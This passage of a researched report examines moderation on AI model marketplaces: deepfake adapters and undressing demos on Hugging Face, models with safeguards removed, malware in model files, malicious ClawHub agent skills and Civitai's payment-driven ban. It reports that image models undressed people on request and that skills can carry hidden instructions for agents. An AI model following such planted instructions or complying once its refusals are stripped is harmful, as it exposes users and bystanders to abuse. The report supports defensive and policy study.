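Senior people have sometimes made these decisions themselves. Delangue publicly negotiated over GPT-4chan, and a co-founder removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing. The co-founder said making models for political purposes broke the terms of the underlying software, and impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's rules. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site still hosted similar models of Joe Biden's voice.

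Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the company's approach as analysing the tensions in each context, with discussion open to the whole company and its community. Judging each case separately seems sensible for a model as odd as GPT-4chan. It is likely to produce uneven results on a site with 3 million models, because staff judge the models people bring to their attention and may never look at similar ones.

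Events in July 2025 suggest that even a direct complaint may not get a model removed. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported on a large collection of models that users had copied from Civitai. More than a week later, the AI news site Transformer found many still up, including dozens made explicitly for pornographic images of female celebrities. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, its reporters sent the company links to every model they had reviewed. Hugging Face removed some, left others up, and did not ban the people who had uploaded them in bulk. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, but she did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company was looking for such models itself.

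Transformer had sent Hugging Face a list of these models, and the policy already prohibited them. Difficulty finding the models or an unclear rule therefore does not explain why some stayed up. Transformer checked soon after sending the list, so the company may have removed more of them later.

### AI Forensics' study of image-editing demos

The most detailed evidence comes from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms. Its study *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examines Spaces, the demos that let visitors run a model in a browser. Hugging Face can switch off any demo that runs on its own machines.

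Bouchaud and Semenzin first looked for safeguards. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, and used a language model to read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these filtered their output, and none filtered the requests or pictures users submitted. Most of the few Spaces with a filter used a ready-made checker that flags explicit images, so adding one takes little skill.

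Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested whether the underlying models would refuse abusive requests, which would make the lack of filters matter less. They took the nine models behind the image-editing demos that the site ranked as most relevant, gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person, and asked once, in plain words, for a topless version. Seven produced one. They used no tricks to get round refusals, so a casual user could expect much the same result. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests like this, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

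Finally, they measured demand with decoy image-editing demos that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In seven days they collected 1,081 unique submissions in 33 languages. They classified the submissions with an AI model and checked a subset by hand. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Type of request | Share reported | Approximate number | Share of all submissions |
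|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 | 73% |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |

Women were the targets of 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable public figure, so rules that protect celebrities would miss nearly all of these requests.

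A later technical note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), gives a lower figure for minors of up to 4.5%. This is apparently a share of all submissions, whereas the 6.7% in the original report is a share of the sexual ones. That 6.7% equals 4.9% of all submissions, so the different base explains most of the gap. The remaining difference is only about four requests, though it is too large to be rounding. Perhaps the researchers reclassified a few people whose age was hard to judge, but Bouchaud and Faddoul do not explain the change. On either figure, the decoys received roughly 50 requests for sexual images of children in a week.

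The share of sexual requests may well be lower than 73%, though Bouchaud and Semenzin consider that figure a lower bound because they did not advertise their demos as sexual. Many photo apps can remove a background, but people whose requests ChatGPT has refused have to look elsewhere. The error message may also have led some of them to reword a request and try again, which would count as a new submission. To protect users' privacy, the decoys recorded no accounts or addresses, so the number of people behind the 1,081 submissions is unknown. A popular demo that works could also attract a rather different mix of requests.

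The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people, and some of those people may have consented. These problems affect the estimate of demand but not the finding that seven of nine prominent models would undress someone on request.

### Hugging Face's reply

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback in the report. US Senator Maggie Hassan cited press accounts of Hugging Face's public response in a letter to the company, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published on 30 July. According to those accounts, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that some filtering would not be technically possible.

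Hugging Face could test the most popular Spaces from the outside, as any visitor can, and switch off the ones that undress people. AI Forensics had a prototype that did this testing automatically about a week after its report came out. People who thought the criticism unfair also objected that Hugging Face cannot moderate Spaces because each one can contain whatever code its author writes. That variety does make it hard to insert one filter that works everywhere, but outside testing doesn't require such a filter.

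Hugging Face's reply treats safeguards as mainly the developers' job. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, complained about this arrangement in a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*: "Only the developer can, if they want, implement some." A developer who adds a filter does extra work and may lose users, while the benefit goes to people who have never heard of the demo, so it isn't surprising that 97% of the demos had no output filter.

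Within two days of publication, Hassan asked the company how many tools capable of making non-consensual sexual images it had found and how many it had removed. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos.

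### Models with safeguards removed

Developers train most language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware. Some people publish altered versions that rarely refuse. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels showed that somebody had removed their safeguards. Many were still there in November.

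These are only about 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face. At ten minutes each, one person could look at all of them in under seven months, so the workload does not explain why they remain. It is harder to decide which of them break the rules. The content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but someone who removes a model's refusals has not necessarily designed it for any of these purposes.

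In early October, Hugging Face removed a model whose uploader had explicitly marketed it for cyberattacks. It left up the same person's other models, including some advertised as unrestricted, as well as models that other uploaders had marketed for attacks. One of those uploaders claimed to have tested a model by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only that one model. It may have acted on the model that someone had reported, as seems to have happened with the models of Xi and Biden.

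### Should a host list them?

George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, worries that downloadable models are now almost as good as the best closed ones, and that anyone can get them without guardrails. Stokel-Walker also cites the AI company Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a downloadable model. GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and in a separate set of tests, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request. A 12% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but browser makers have usually fixed publicly known flaws, so people who install updates face less risk.

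The usual reply is that criminals can remove the safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts this but thinks offering finished models to everyone is different. He is probably right about casual attackers, who may lack the skill or patience to remove the safeguards. But a well-organised criminal group would lose little if Hugging Face banned such models.

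Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, says the process only "turns a model into an answering machine" and that people don't necessarily use the result for harm. Many users have ordinary reasons for wanting fewer refusals, such as writing violent fiction. Security professionals need attack code to test their own networks, and their requests can look just like an intruder's. Safety researchers use such models to find out what a model could do if its refusals failed.

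The argument from defence is strongest for open models in general. Jensen Huang says that open AI gives defenders an "asymmetric advantage", because far more people may be working to protect systems than to attack them. Stokel-Walker mentions that AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* reports that Hugging Face responded with the help of Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model. Presumably Nvidia had not removed the model's safeguards, so the incident is only weak evidence that defenders need models without them.

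Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish the technique, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

The risk of removing a model's refusals depends largely on how capable the original model was. A model too weak to write useful malware still cannot write it once its refusals are gone, so a ban on all 6,500 models would inconvenience many people for little benefit. For the few models capable enough to matter, gating looks better than a ban or an open listing. Security professionals and researchers can explain who they are and wait a day for approval, while many casual attackers would give up.

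Hugging Face's current gates are poorly suited to this because uploaders control them. One of the models that Stokel-Walker found requires users to accept conditions, but someone who advertises a model for attacks has little reason to turn anyone away. Hugging Face would have to approve the requests itself, and an approved user could still pass the file on.

### Nvidia's purchase

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, of which about $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention scheme. The deal has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. According to Delangue, Huang's brief departure as Nvidia's chief executive, from 12 November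 until 1 December, had not stopped the deal.

Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Delangue had called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. But in the summer of 2026, he approached Nvidia himself. He later said Hugging Face needed more resources and scale.

*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to be buying the company mainly for its current income. Open models help Nvidia sell chips, since businesses and governments that run their own models need hardware. *Jensen Huang's Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia's Open AI Strategy* (Jolyen) points out that this matters more to Nvidia as Google and OpenAI develop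 their own processors.

An owner that sells chips would probably gain little from leaving harmful models up, although any model that people download and run could add to demand for its hardware. For sexual deepfakes the gain must be tiny, because people don't buy data-centre hardware to run an adapter that makes images of a classmate, and an undressing demo on Hugging Face's own machines uses computing power that the company could sell. Models with safeguards removed may bring in a few more chip sales, but many of their users would otherwise run the ordinary version on the same hardware.

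Nvidia's political interests probably matter more. In July 2026, both companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to impose undue limits on open-weight models, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. A scandal over deepfakes of schoolchildren would help the people who want such limits, so Nvidia has good reason to remove undressing tools. It has less reason to restrict capable general models, because doing so would amount to admitting that some open weights are too dangerous to distribute freely.

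Nvidia could also pay for far more review than Hugging Face can, and it would be a more attractive target for lawsuits. But Nvidia's wealth would not necessarily make Hugging Face a careful host. In his announcement, Huang specifically promises that developers will be able to choose their own chips and cloud providers. On safety, he says only that Nvidia's engineering and infrastructure can help improve it, along with reliability and several other things.

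Nvidia's ownership could make some removals harder. Nvidia has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face, so people would suspect a commercial motive if the site took down a competitor's model. US Justice Department officials have already asked whether owning the site would give Nvidia control over one of the main channels through which AI reaches its users, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia might respond by leaving doubtful models up. It could instead publish clear criteria and a record of what it removes, so that competitors could check whether it treats their models like its own.

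## Malicious files in uploaded models: when users are the victims

People who download a model expect a file of numbers, but some model files can also run a program on their computers. An attacker who uploads such a file can steal the passwords of anyone who loads it. The victims are the marketplace's own users, so if the economic argument is right, the marketplace should screen for malware more strictly than for tools that harm bystanders.

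### How a model file can run code

PyTorch, one of the most widely used toolkits for building models, has long saved them in pickle, a general-purpose Python format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the computer carries them out when someone loads the file. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, these instructions can run code that the file's author chose. The code runs before the user types a prompt, and the model may then work normally, so the user may never suspect anything.

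Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which holds only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. Loading the weights no longer runs instructions supplied by the uploader, so users don't have to rely on a scanner to spot malicious ones. The software also rejects files containing data that the description doesn't account for, according to Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). Since version 2.6, PyTorch's default settings have also blocked the usual kind of malicious pickle file, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

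A model can include unsafe files even if its weights are in a safe format. Some models come with extra program files, which Hugging Face's software should run only with the user's permission. In July 2026 the security company Zafran described flaws that let attackers bypass this check in Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which people download about 7 million times a month. Zafran had reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a fix on 1 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

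### What Hugging Face checks and what users see

Hugging Face scans every file whenever someone uploads or changes it, usually within a few minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. It started with two checks of its own. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, looks for known viruses. Picklescan, which Hugging Face built with Microsoft, lists the outside functions that a pickle file refers to, without running the file. Both were in use by January 2024, when the security company Protect AI compared them with its own scanner.

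Other companies have since added scanners, including Protect AI in late 2024. JFrog added its own in March 2025, with a "JFrog Certified" checkmark to show developers which models are safer, according to DevOpsDigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* (2025). In August 2025, Cisco committed to scanning every public file with an updated version of ClamAV, according to Gixtools' *Cisco teams with Hugging Face for AI model anti-malware*. In October 2025, Hugging Face began showing results from VirusTotal (2025), a Google service that combines dozens of antivirus programs, with a link to the full public report.

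Hugging Face shows visitors an "ok" or "infected" badge beside each file, and a warning on the page if any file is unsafe. For each pickle file, it also lists the outside functions the file imports and highlights suspicious ones. The site does not automatically remove a file that gets a bad result, but advises the owner to delete it. It tells users that its pickle check is "not 100% foolproof" and that they are responsible for deciding what is safe.

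Many developers never see the badges because their programs download models directly. Protect AI found in January 2024 that such downloads came with no warning. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) still described users as having "little to no protection". That seems fair for users whose software downloads models automatically, but too harsh for those who read the model's page.

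Warnings are a reasonable compromise when the person reading them is the one at risk. A similar warning on an adapter that makes sexual images of a classmate would not protect her, and might help people find the adapter.

### How much the scanners find and miss

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories, the folders that hold models. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7% of the repositories if each holds one model. In the previous 30 days, the company had answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face, at 7.94 milliseconds each.

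Many of these warnings are false alarms. JFrog complained of a "high volume" of them when it joined, and Hugging Face acknowledges in *Third-party scanner* that code inside a model file is not always malicious. In January 2024, Protect AI found that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models could run code of the uploader's choosing. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) reported that all 3,354 contained malicious code, but Protect AI had shown only that they used functions capable of running it, so some of the 1,347 may have been harmless.

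False alarms are hard to avoid when real attacks are rare. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories for one family of attack on GGUF files, a format popular with people who run language models at home. He found five malicious repositories. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, counts 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. At that rate, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless repositories would raise about 450 false alarms for each real attack.

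Antivirus programs missed the malware in Düzgün's tests. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads when he published his findings and 2,807 by the next day, when Faisal reported that Hugging Face had disabled them. There were probably far fewer victims than the title of Düzgün's article implies, because one person can download a file several times and loading the model did not by itself start the malware. Faisal also reported that a copy of one model was still available from Ollama, another site that distributes models.

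Scanners have missed other attacks for much longer. Two malicious models found in early 2025 had apparently been on Hugging Face for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). They looked more like a test of a new method than a serious attack. Hugging Face removed them quickly after the security company ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, and also improved Picklescan.

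In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. It collected about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), though the attackers had probably inflated the number to make the model look trustworthy. Hugging Face later disabled it. In a small attack on 24 November, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, even though one of the models had triggered no warning, and JFrog found no real victims.

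### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

ClawHub had a worse problem and was much less prepared for it. It is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can send messages, handle files and run commands for its user. ClawHub's listings, called skills, are written instructions for a task, sometimes with program files attached. In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill by uploading a single file, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

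The security company Koi examined 2,857 skills and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reports that 335 of them seemed to come from a single campaign. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers wanted passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that give programs access to paid AI services.

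OpenClaw added VirusTotal scanning the same month. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub scans every skill, approves those that appear benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub repeats the scan daily in case a harmless skill has changed, and signed-in users can report skills. OpenClaw warned that this was "not a silver bullet", because a skill with no virus in it can still contain plain-English instructions for an agent to do something harmful.

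The operator later added more checks. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of skills before they enter the catalogue. A language model uses the results of three scanners and information about a skill's origin to classify it as clean, suspicious or malicious. In a 31 May snapshot, it had classified 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) as malicious and another 37.8% as suspicious. Koc and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenClaw or Nvidia, stress that "suspicious" means a skill needs a closer look, often because it requests broad powers.

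The fall from 12% to 0.3% is weak evidence that the new review worked, because Koi and ClawHub judged skills differently and the marketplace had grown more than twentyfold. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET also found about one malicious skill in 300 when it examined roughly 900,000, so ClawHub's rate in May may be fairly ordinary. The change in procedure is better evidence of the operator's incentives. The operator went from almost no review to checking every listing within weeks of a scandal in which its users were the victims.

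### Money, automation and speed

Hugging Face does not appear to publish what it spends on malware or on sexual deepfakes, but other companies have clearly put much more into fighting malware, and they have commercial reasons to do so. Protect AI sells businesses a product that blocks dangerous downloads instead of just labelling them, and VirusTotal expects its partnership with Hugging Face to expand its research into threats against AI models. No comparable industry tests undressing tools on behalf of the women who might appear in the pictures, and AI Forensics, which did test them, is a non-profit.

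Hugging Face's software checks every file for malware without waiting for a complaint, whereas for sexual deepfakes the company relies heavily on reports.

Malware also puts the host at risk. The AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got in through a malicious dataset and reached some of its internal data and credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. By contrast, many of the deepfake adapters that 404 Media wrote about in July 2025 were still online more than a week later.

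This comparison makes the malware screening look somewhat better than it is, because it covers only what happens after Hugging Face learns of a problem. In one case, outsiders took eight months to find the problem.

### Is malware simply easier to detect?

The difference might depend mostly on whether people agree that a file is unacceptable and whether a scanner can detect the problem, and little on who gets hurt. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't send its user's passwords to a stranger, and a scanner can sometimes find the code that would do it, but no scanner can tell from an adapter whether the woman it depicts consented.

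But malware is harder to detect than this suggests. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of the skills flagged by any of ClawHub's three scanners were flagged by only one. Some disagreement is expected because the scanners look for different things, but a marketplace that relied on only one of them would miss a lot. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested a scanner from the security company Snyk on a collection of malicious and harmless skills. Of the skills the scanner flagged, 93% were malicious, but it caught only 29% of the malicious skills in the collection. Hugging Face responded to similar difficulties by adding more scanners and promoting a safer file format. Malware is easier to deal with today partly because people have worked on it for years.

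A better test is what a host does once someone has told it about a problem, since it no longer has to detect anything.

| What was on Hugging Face | Who was at risk | Did users want it? | What Hugging Face did after outsiders raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models with hidden malware | People who downloaded them | No | Disabled all five by the next day |
| Malware for Android phones | Phone owners, mostly not users of the site | No | Took it down quickly |
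| 3,501 pages leading to malware | Players of the game Roblox | No | Disabled them |
| Models marketed for cyberattacks | Bystanders | Yes | Removed one and left others up |
| Adapters for sexual images of celebrities | Bystanders | Yes | Removed some and left others up |

Hugging Face sometimes acts promptly to protect people who are not its customers. Victims of the Android malware had probably never heard of Hugging Face. They had installed a fake security app, which fetched the malware from the site. The attackers had uploaded a new version about every 15 minutes for 29 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware*, but Hugging Face acted quickly once the security company Bitdefender contacted it. It also disabled the Roblox pages after a report from JFrog, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake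 game-cheat pages*.

One likely reason is that removing malware takes away nothing users want, whereas banning celebrity adapters or models without safeguards might drive away the people who use them. Hugging Face also has its reputation to protect. Bitdefender points out that attackers choose well-known sites because security software tends to trust them. If that software began to treat Hugging Face as dangerous, ordinary developers could have trouble downloading models.

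A clear definition also makes malware easier to screen for. People can reasonably disagree about models for cyberattacks, but Hugging Face's rules already banned the celebrity adapters, and reporters had sent it a list. The ease of spotting malware explains some of the difference in automated screening, but not why Hugging Face left those adapters up. These are only five cases, and reporters tend to write about failures, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

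A review set up to protect users can also protect other people. ClawHub, for example, blocked a skill that promoted ways to bypass websites' bot checks, though the person installing it was not the likely victim. Koc and colleagues think a marketplace can reasonably refuse such a tool even when malware scanners find nothing. Hugging Face could have a language model read its listings in the same way, but this would catch only uploaders who openly state an abusive purpose.

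## Civitai: safety rules imposed by payment companies

Civitai, a marketplace for image models, had even less commercial reason than Hugging Face to remove models that harmed bystanders, because models of real people were popular with its users. But it banned all models of real people in May 2025, after payment companies required the ban before they would even discuss handling the site's card payments.

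### Free models, paid images and bounties

Justin Maier founded Civitai in 2022, according to LA Weekly. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024.

Most models and adapters on the site are free to download. Civitai makes money by selling memberships and a site currency called Buzz, which costs a dollar per 1,000. Users spend Buzz to generate images on the site. Creators earn Buzz when others generate images with their models, and some creators can exchange it for cash. Civitai therefore depends on many small card payments from the public, which makes it much more vulnerable to payment companies than a host that mainly serves businesses.

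Since October 2023, users have also been able to post bounties. They describe an image or model they want and offer Buzz, and other users compete to make it. A bounty for an adapter can do lasting harm because the winner produces a reusable file.

### Models of real people before the ban

Until May 2025, Civitai let people upload models of real people as long as the pictures advertising them were not sexual. This rule achieved little because people downloaded these models along with models of sexual acts, which Civitai also hosted, then made sexual pictures on their own machines and posted them elsewhere (Maiberg, 2025, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Most of the models of real people showed film stars and minor internet celebrities, but some showed private people.

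Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) give the largest count in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They collected the public data on every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024, but did not run any of the models. They found 34,439 models with a total of 14.9 million downloads, and 80% of the models were adapters. The 100 most popular models accounted for only about 10% of the downloads, so a ban covering just the most famous people would have missed most of the downloads.

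To find out whom such models depict, Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand a separate sample of 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Roughly nine in ten of these deepfake models were on Civitai, where they received about 12% of the sample's downloads.

These figures measure what was available better than they measure abuse. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "nude", though 14.5% had the tag "sexy", and uploaders had good reason to be discreet. Tag counts also miss any model whose uploader didn't use the tag. Some people who downloaded the models presumably made harmless pictures, but a single downloaded model can be used to make thousands of abusive ones.

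The models earned their makers very little directly. Hawkins and colleagues put total tips at about $1,500, or four cents per model. Civitai probably kept the models mainly because they attracted visitors. Uploading was quite concentrated, and one account uploaded 975 models, so banning a few busy accounts would have been an easy first step.

Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 public bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and classified what people asked for, using a language model and Civitai's own ratings of the example pictures. One person then checked every suspected deepfake request and confirmed 323, of which 289 were for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men. Only 24 were openly sexual, but this surely understates the problem, because a buyer who gets an adapter can make sexual pictures in private. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake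 porn; authorities stepping in* reports that 86% of the deepfake requests involved adapters.

Civitai was supposed to put a notice on requests, called bounties, that involved real people. The notice stated that only non-sexual images were allowed and included instructions for the person depicted to request removal. Ghosh and colleagues found it on 86% of the non-sexual deepfake requests but only 58% (14 of 24) of the sexual ones. In August 2024, Civitai banned all bounties for real people, but users kept posting them.

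Civitai did much better at keeping out models meant for making sexual images of children, which suggests it could screen uploads when it considered the problem serious enough. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload such models, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to depict minors realistically.

### Suppliers withdraw their services

Outside pressure on Civitai began in November 2023, when 404 Media reported that people were using bounties to obtain sexual deepfakes, including some of a private citizen. Civitai added a filter against explicit images of certain celebrities.

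On 5 December, 404 Media reported on internal messages from OctoML, the company whose computers generated Civitai's images. The messages showed that OctoML knew some users were making sexual images of real people and images that "could be categorized as child pornography". According to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, OctoML first planned to keep Civitai as a customer and blocked all explicit images, but ended the contract within days. Civitai introduced a compulsory add-on that stopped its generator from drawing children when a request contained sexual themes.

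These measures applied to images people generated on the site, but most of the problems came from files they downloaded. Civitai continued to offer image generation without OctoML, and the number of models of real people grew, with users uploading almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

Payment companies had more leverage. According to Civitai (2025), they told the site in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tried to satisfy them with narrower restrictions. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that in April the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes, hypnosis and guns pointed at people. Civitai did not yet ban content showing real people, but it made that content harder to find and stopped anyone from earning money from it.

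The compromise failed. On 20 May, Civitai announced that its card processor would stop serving it on the 23rd. The processor left a day early, on the 22nd, without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). On the 23rd, Civitai said it was removing all models and images of real people. Maiberg quotes its explanation that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be finished that week.

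Civitai also cited new American and European legislation, so pressure from payment companies may not have been the only reason it removed models of real people. But the talks with those companies set the deadline, and Civitai had openly valued these models, so the new laws alone probably wouldn't have made it remove them so quickly.

### Civitai since the ban

The ban did not bring card payments back. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, while Civitai tried gift cards and cryptocurrency.

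In October 2025, Civitai turned Civitai Green, a version of the site without sexual content, into a separate service that accepted cards through the payment company Stripe. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) credits the company's improved moderation for the deal with Stripe. Civitai had begun scanning images with AI, checking for celebrities and other real people, and asking users to rate pictures. When payment companies demanded in April that it ban new categories of content, Civitai could enforce the bans within hours instead of weeks.

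Civitai calls this moderation "a competitive advantage". As in Hua and Spier's model, checking benefited the platform because outsiders could see it. In Civitai's case, the outsiders were payment companies and the benefit was access to card payments.

By the autumn of 2026, Civitai was running two sites. Sogni's *Civitai alternative*, a competitor's page, says that sexual content moved to a separate address in April and that users there could pay only in cryptocurrency. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) shows that both sites offer the same model files. An uploader can write a different title and description for each site, and Civitai checks the main site's version for sexual content.

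Keeping sexual content on a separate site addresses the payment companies' objection but doesn't protect the people in the pictures. They still depend on the ban on models of real people, which Civitai has not enforced very well. Biometric Update reported in February 2026 that deepfake requests and responses were still on the site. Private people are especially hard to protect because, as Maiberg points out, an automated system that recognises celebrities won't recognise them.

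Civitai still allows bounties, and in November 2026 it added a service that lets users hire creators to make adapters and videos. This could revive the old problem with bounties, although only eligible creators can take part and Civitai indicates that it moderates the service.

### Where the banned models went

Civitai's policy changes earlier in May prompted a group on Discord to start saving models, and the group had more than 100 members by the time Civitai announced the full ban. Many models disappeared sooner than the members expected, and one said that "many thousands" could not be backed up. A marketplace that wants to limit copying should probably remove models before announcing a ban on them.

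404 Media found that by July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had counted about 200 deepfake models there in December 2024, though they looked only at certain popular ones. The 5,000 copies are equal in number to about 15% of the "Celebrity" models they had found on Civitai. Users may have copied the most popular models first, so the copies could represent a much larger share of past downloads.

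Other users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site with a tool for importing models from Civitai. In July 2025, about seven weeks after Civitai's ban, Tensor.Art announced restrictions on sexual content and depictions of celebrities. It also switched off the import tool. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) quotes Tensor.Art's explanation that "credit card organizations and regulatory authorities" had forced it to act.

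Tensor.Art called the restrictions temporary, but they seem to have had a lasting effect. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left the site out of a January 2026 count because the site actively moderated sexual content.

Payment companies can thus help with the weakest-link problem, in which the least careful host undermines the others. Civitai and Tensor.Art both needed to take cards, so users who left one for the other soon faced similar rules. Hugging Face depends much less on small card payments and does not appear to have faced the same pressure. It became the main known host for the banned models.

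Rivals also have a reason to attract displaced users. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, cites a 2026 blog post in which another marketplace gave advice on finding models that Civitai had deleted. It also cites a public list of sites that mirror Civitai's content.

### Did the ban reduce abuse?

The ban almost certainly made models of real people harder to get, at least for a while. The largest site removed them, many had no backup, and the most obvious alternative soon restricted them too. Maiberg found users of a channel for sexual deepfakes complaining that models were already gone, and one prolific creator there said the removals "really affect me". But Maiberg expected the effect to be brief, because the people who made the models could upload them again elsewhere.

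Evidence from early 2026 supports some of that pessimism. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make sexual images. Posters had shared links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, and 98.7% of these were on a single archive site, which Cui and colleagues decline to name. Of the models on that site, 63% had at some point disappeared from the marketplace where they were first published.

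The 63% shows that a committed community could still get models long after the big marketplaces had removed them. It does not measure how often takedown fails in general, because it comes from an archive of deleted models. Casual users, who don't visit such boards, may have had much more trouble finding them.

Whether people made fewer abusive images after the ban is unknown. Nobody appears to have counted them in the same places before and after it, and people who generate images at home leave no public record unless they share them. Existing copies of the banned models still worked, so the ban would mostly have affected newcomers and people looking for a model of someone new.

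The technology also changed. An adapter of a particular person typically needs at least 20 photographs, which are easy to find for a celebrity, but newer tools can make a sexual image or video from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues estimate that 56% of the sexual fakes on the board showed people who were not celebrities. They contrast this with 4.7% in earlier research, but that research studied sites that catered to people interested in celebrities, so part of the increase comes from the different choice of sites. Their software for recognising celebrities was also wrong about 12% of the time in a small test.

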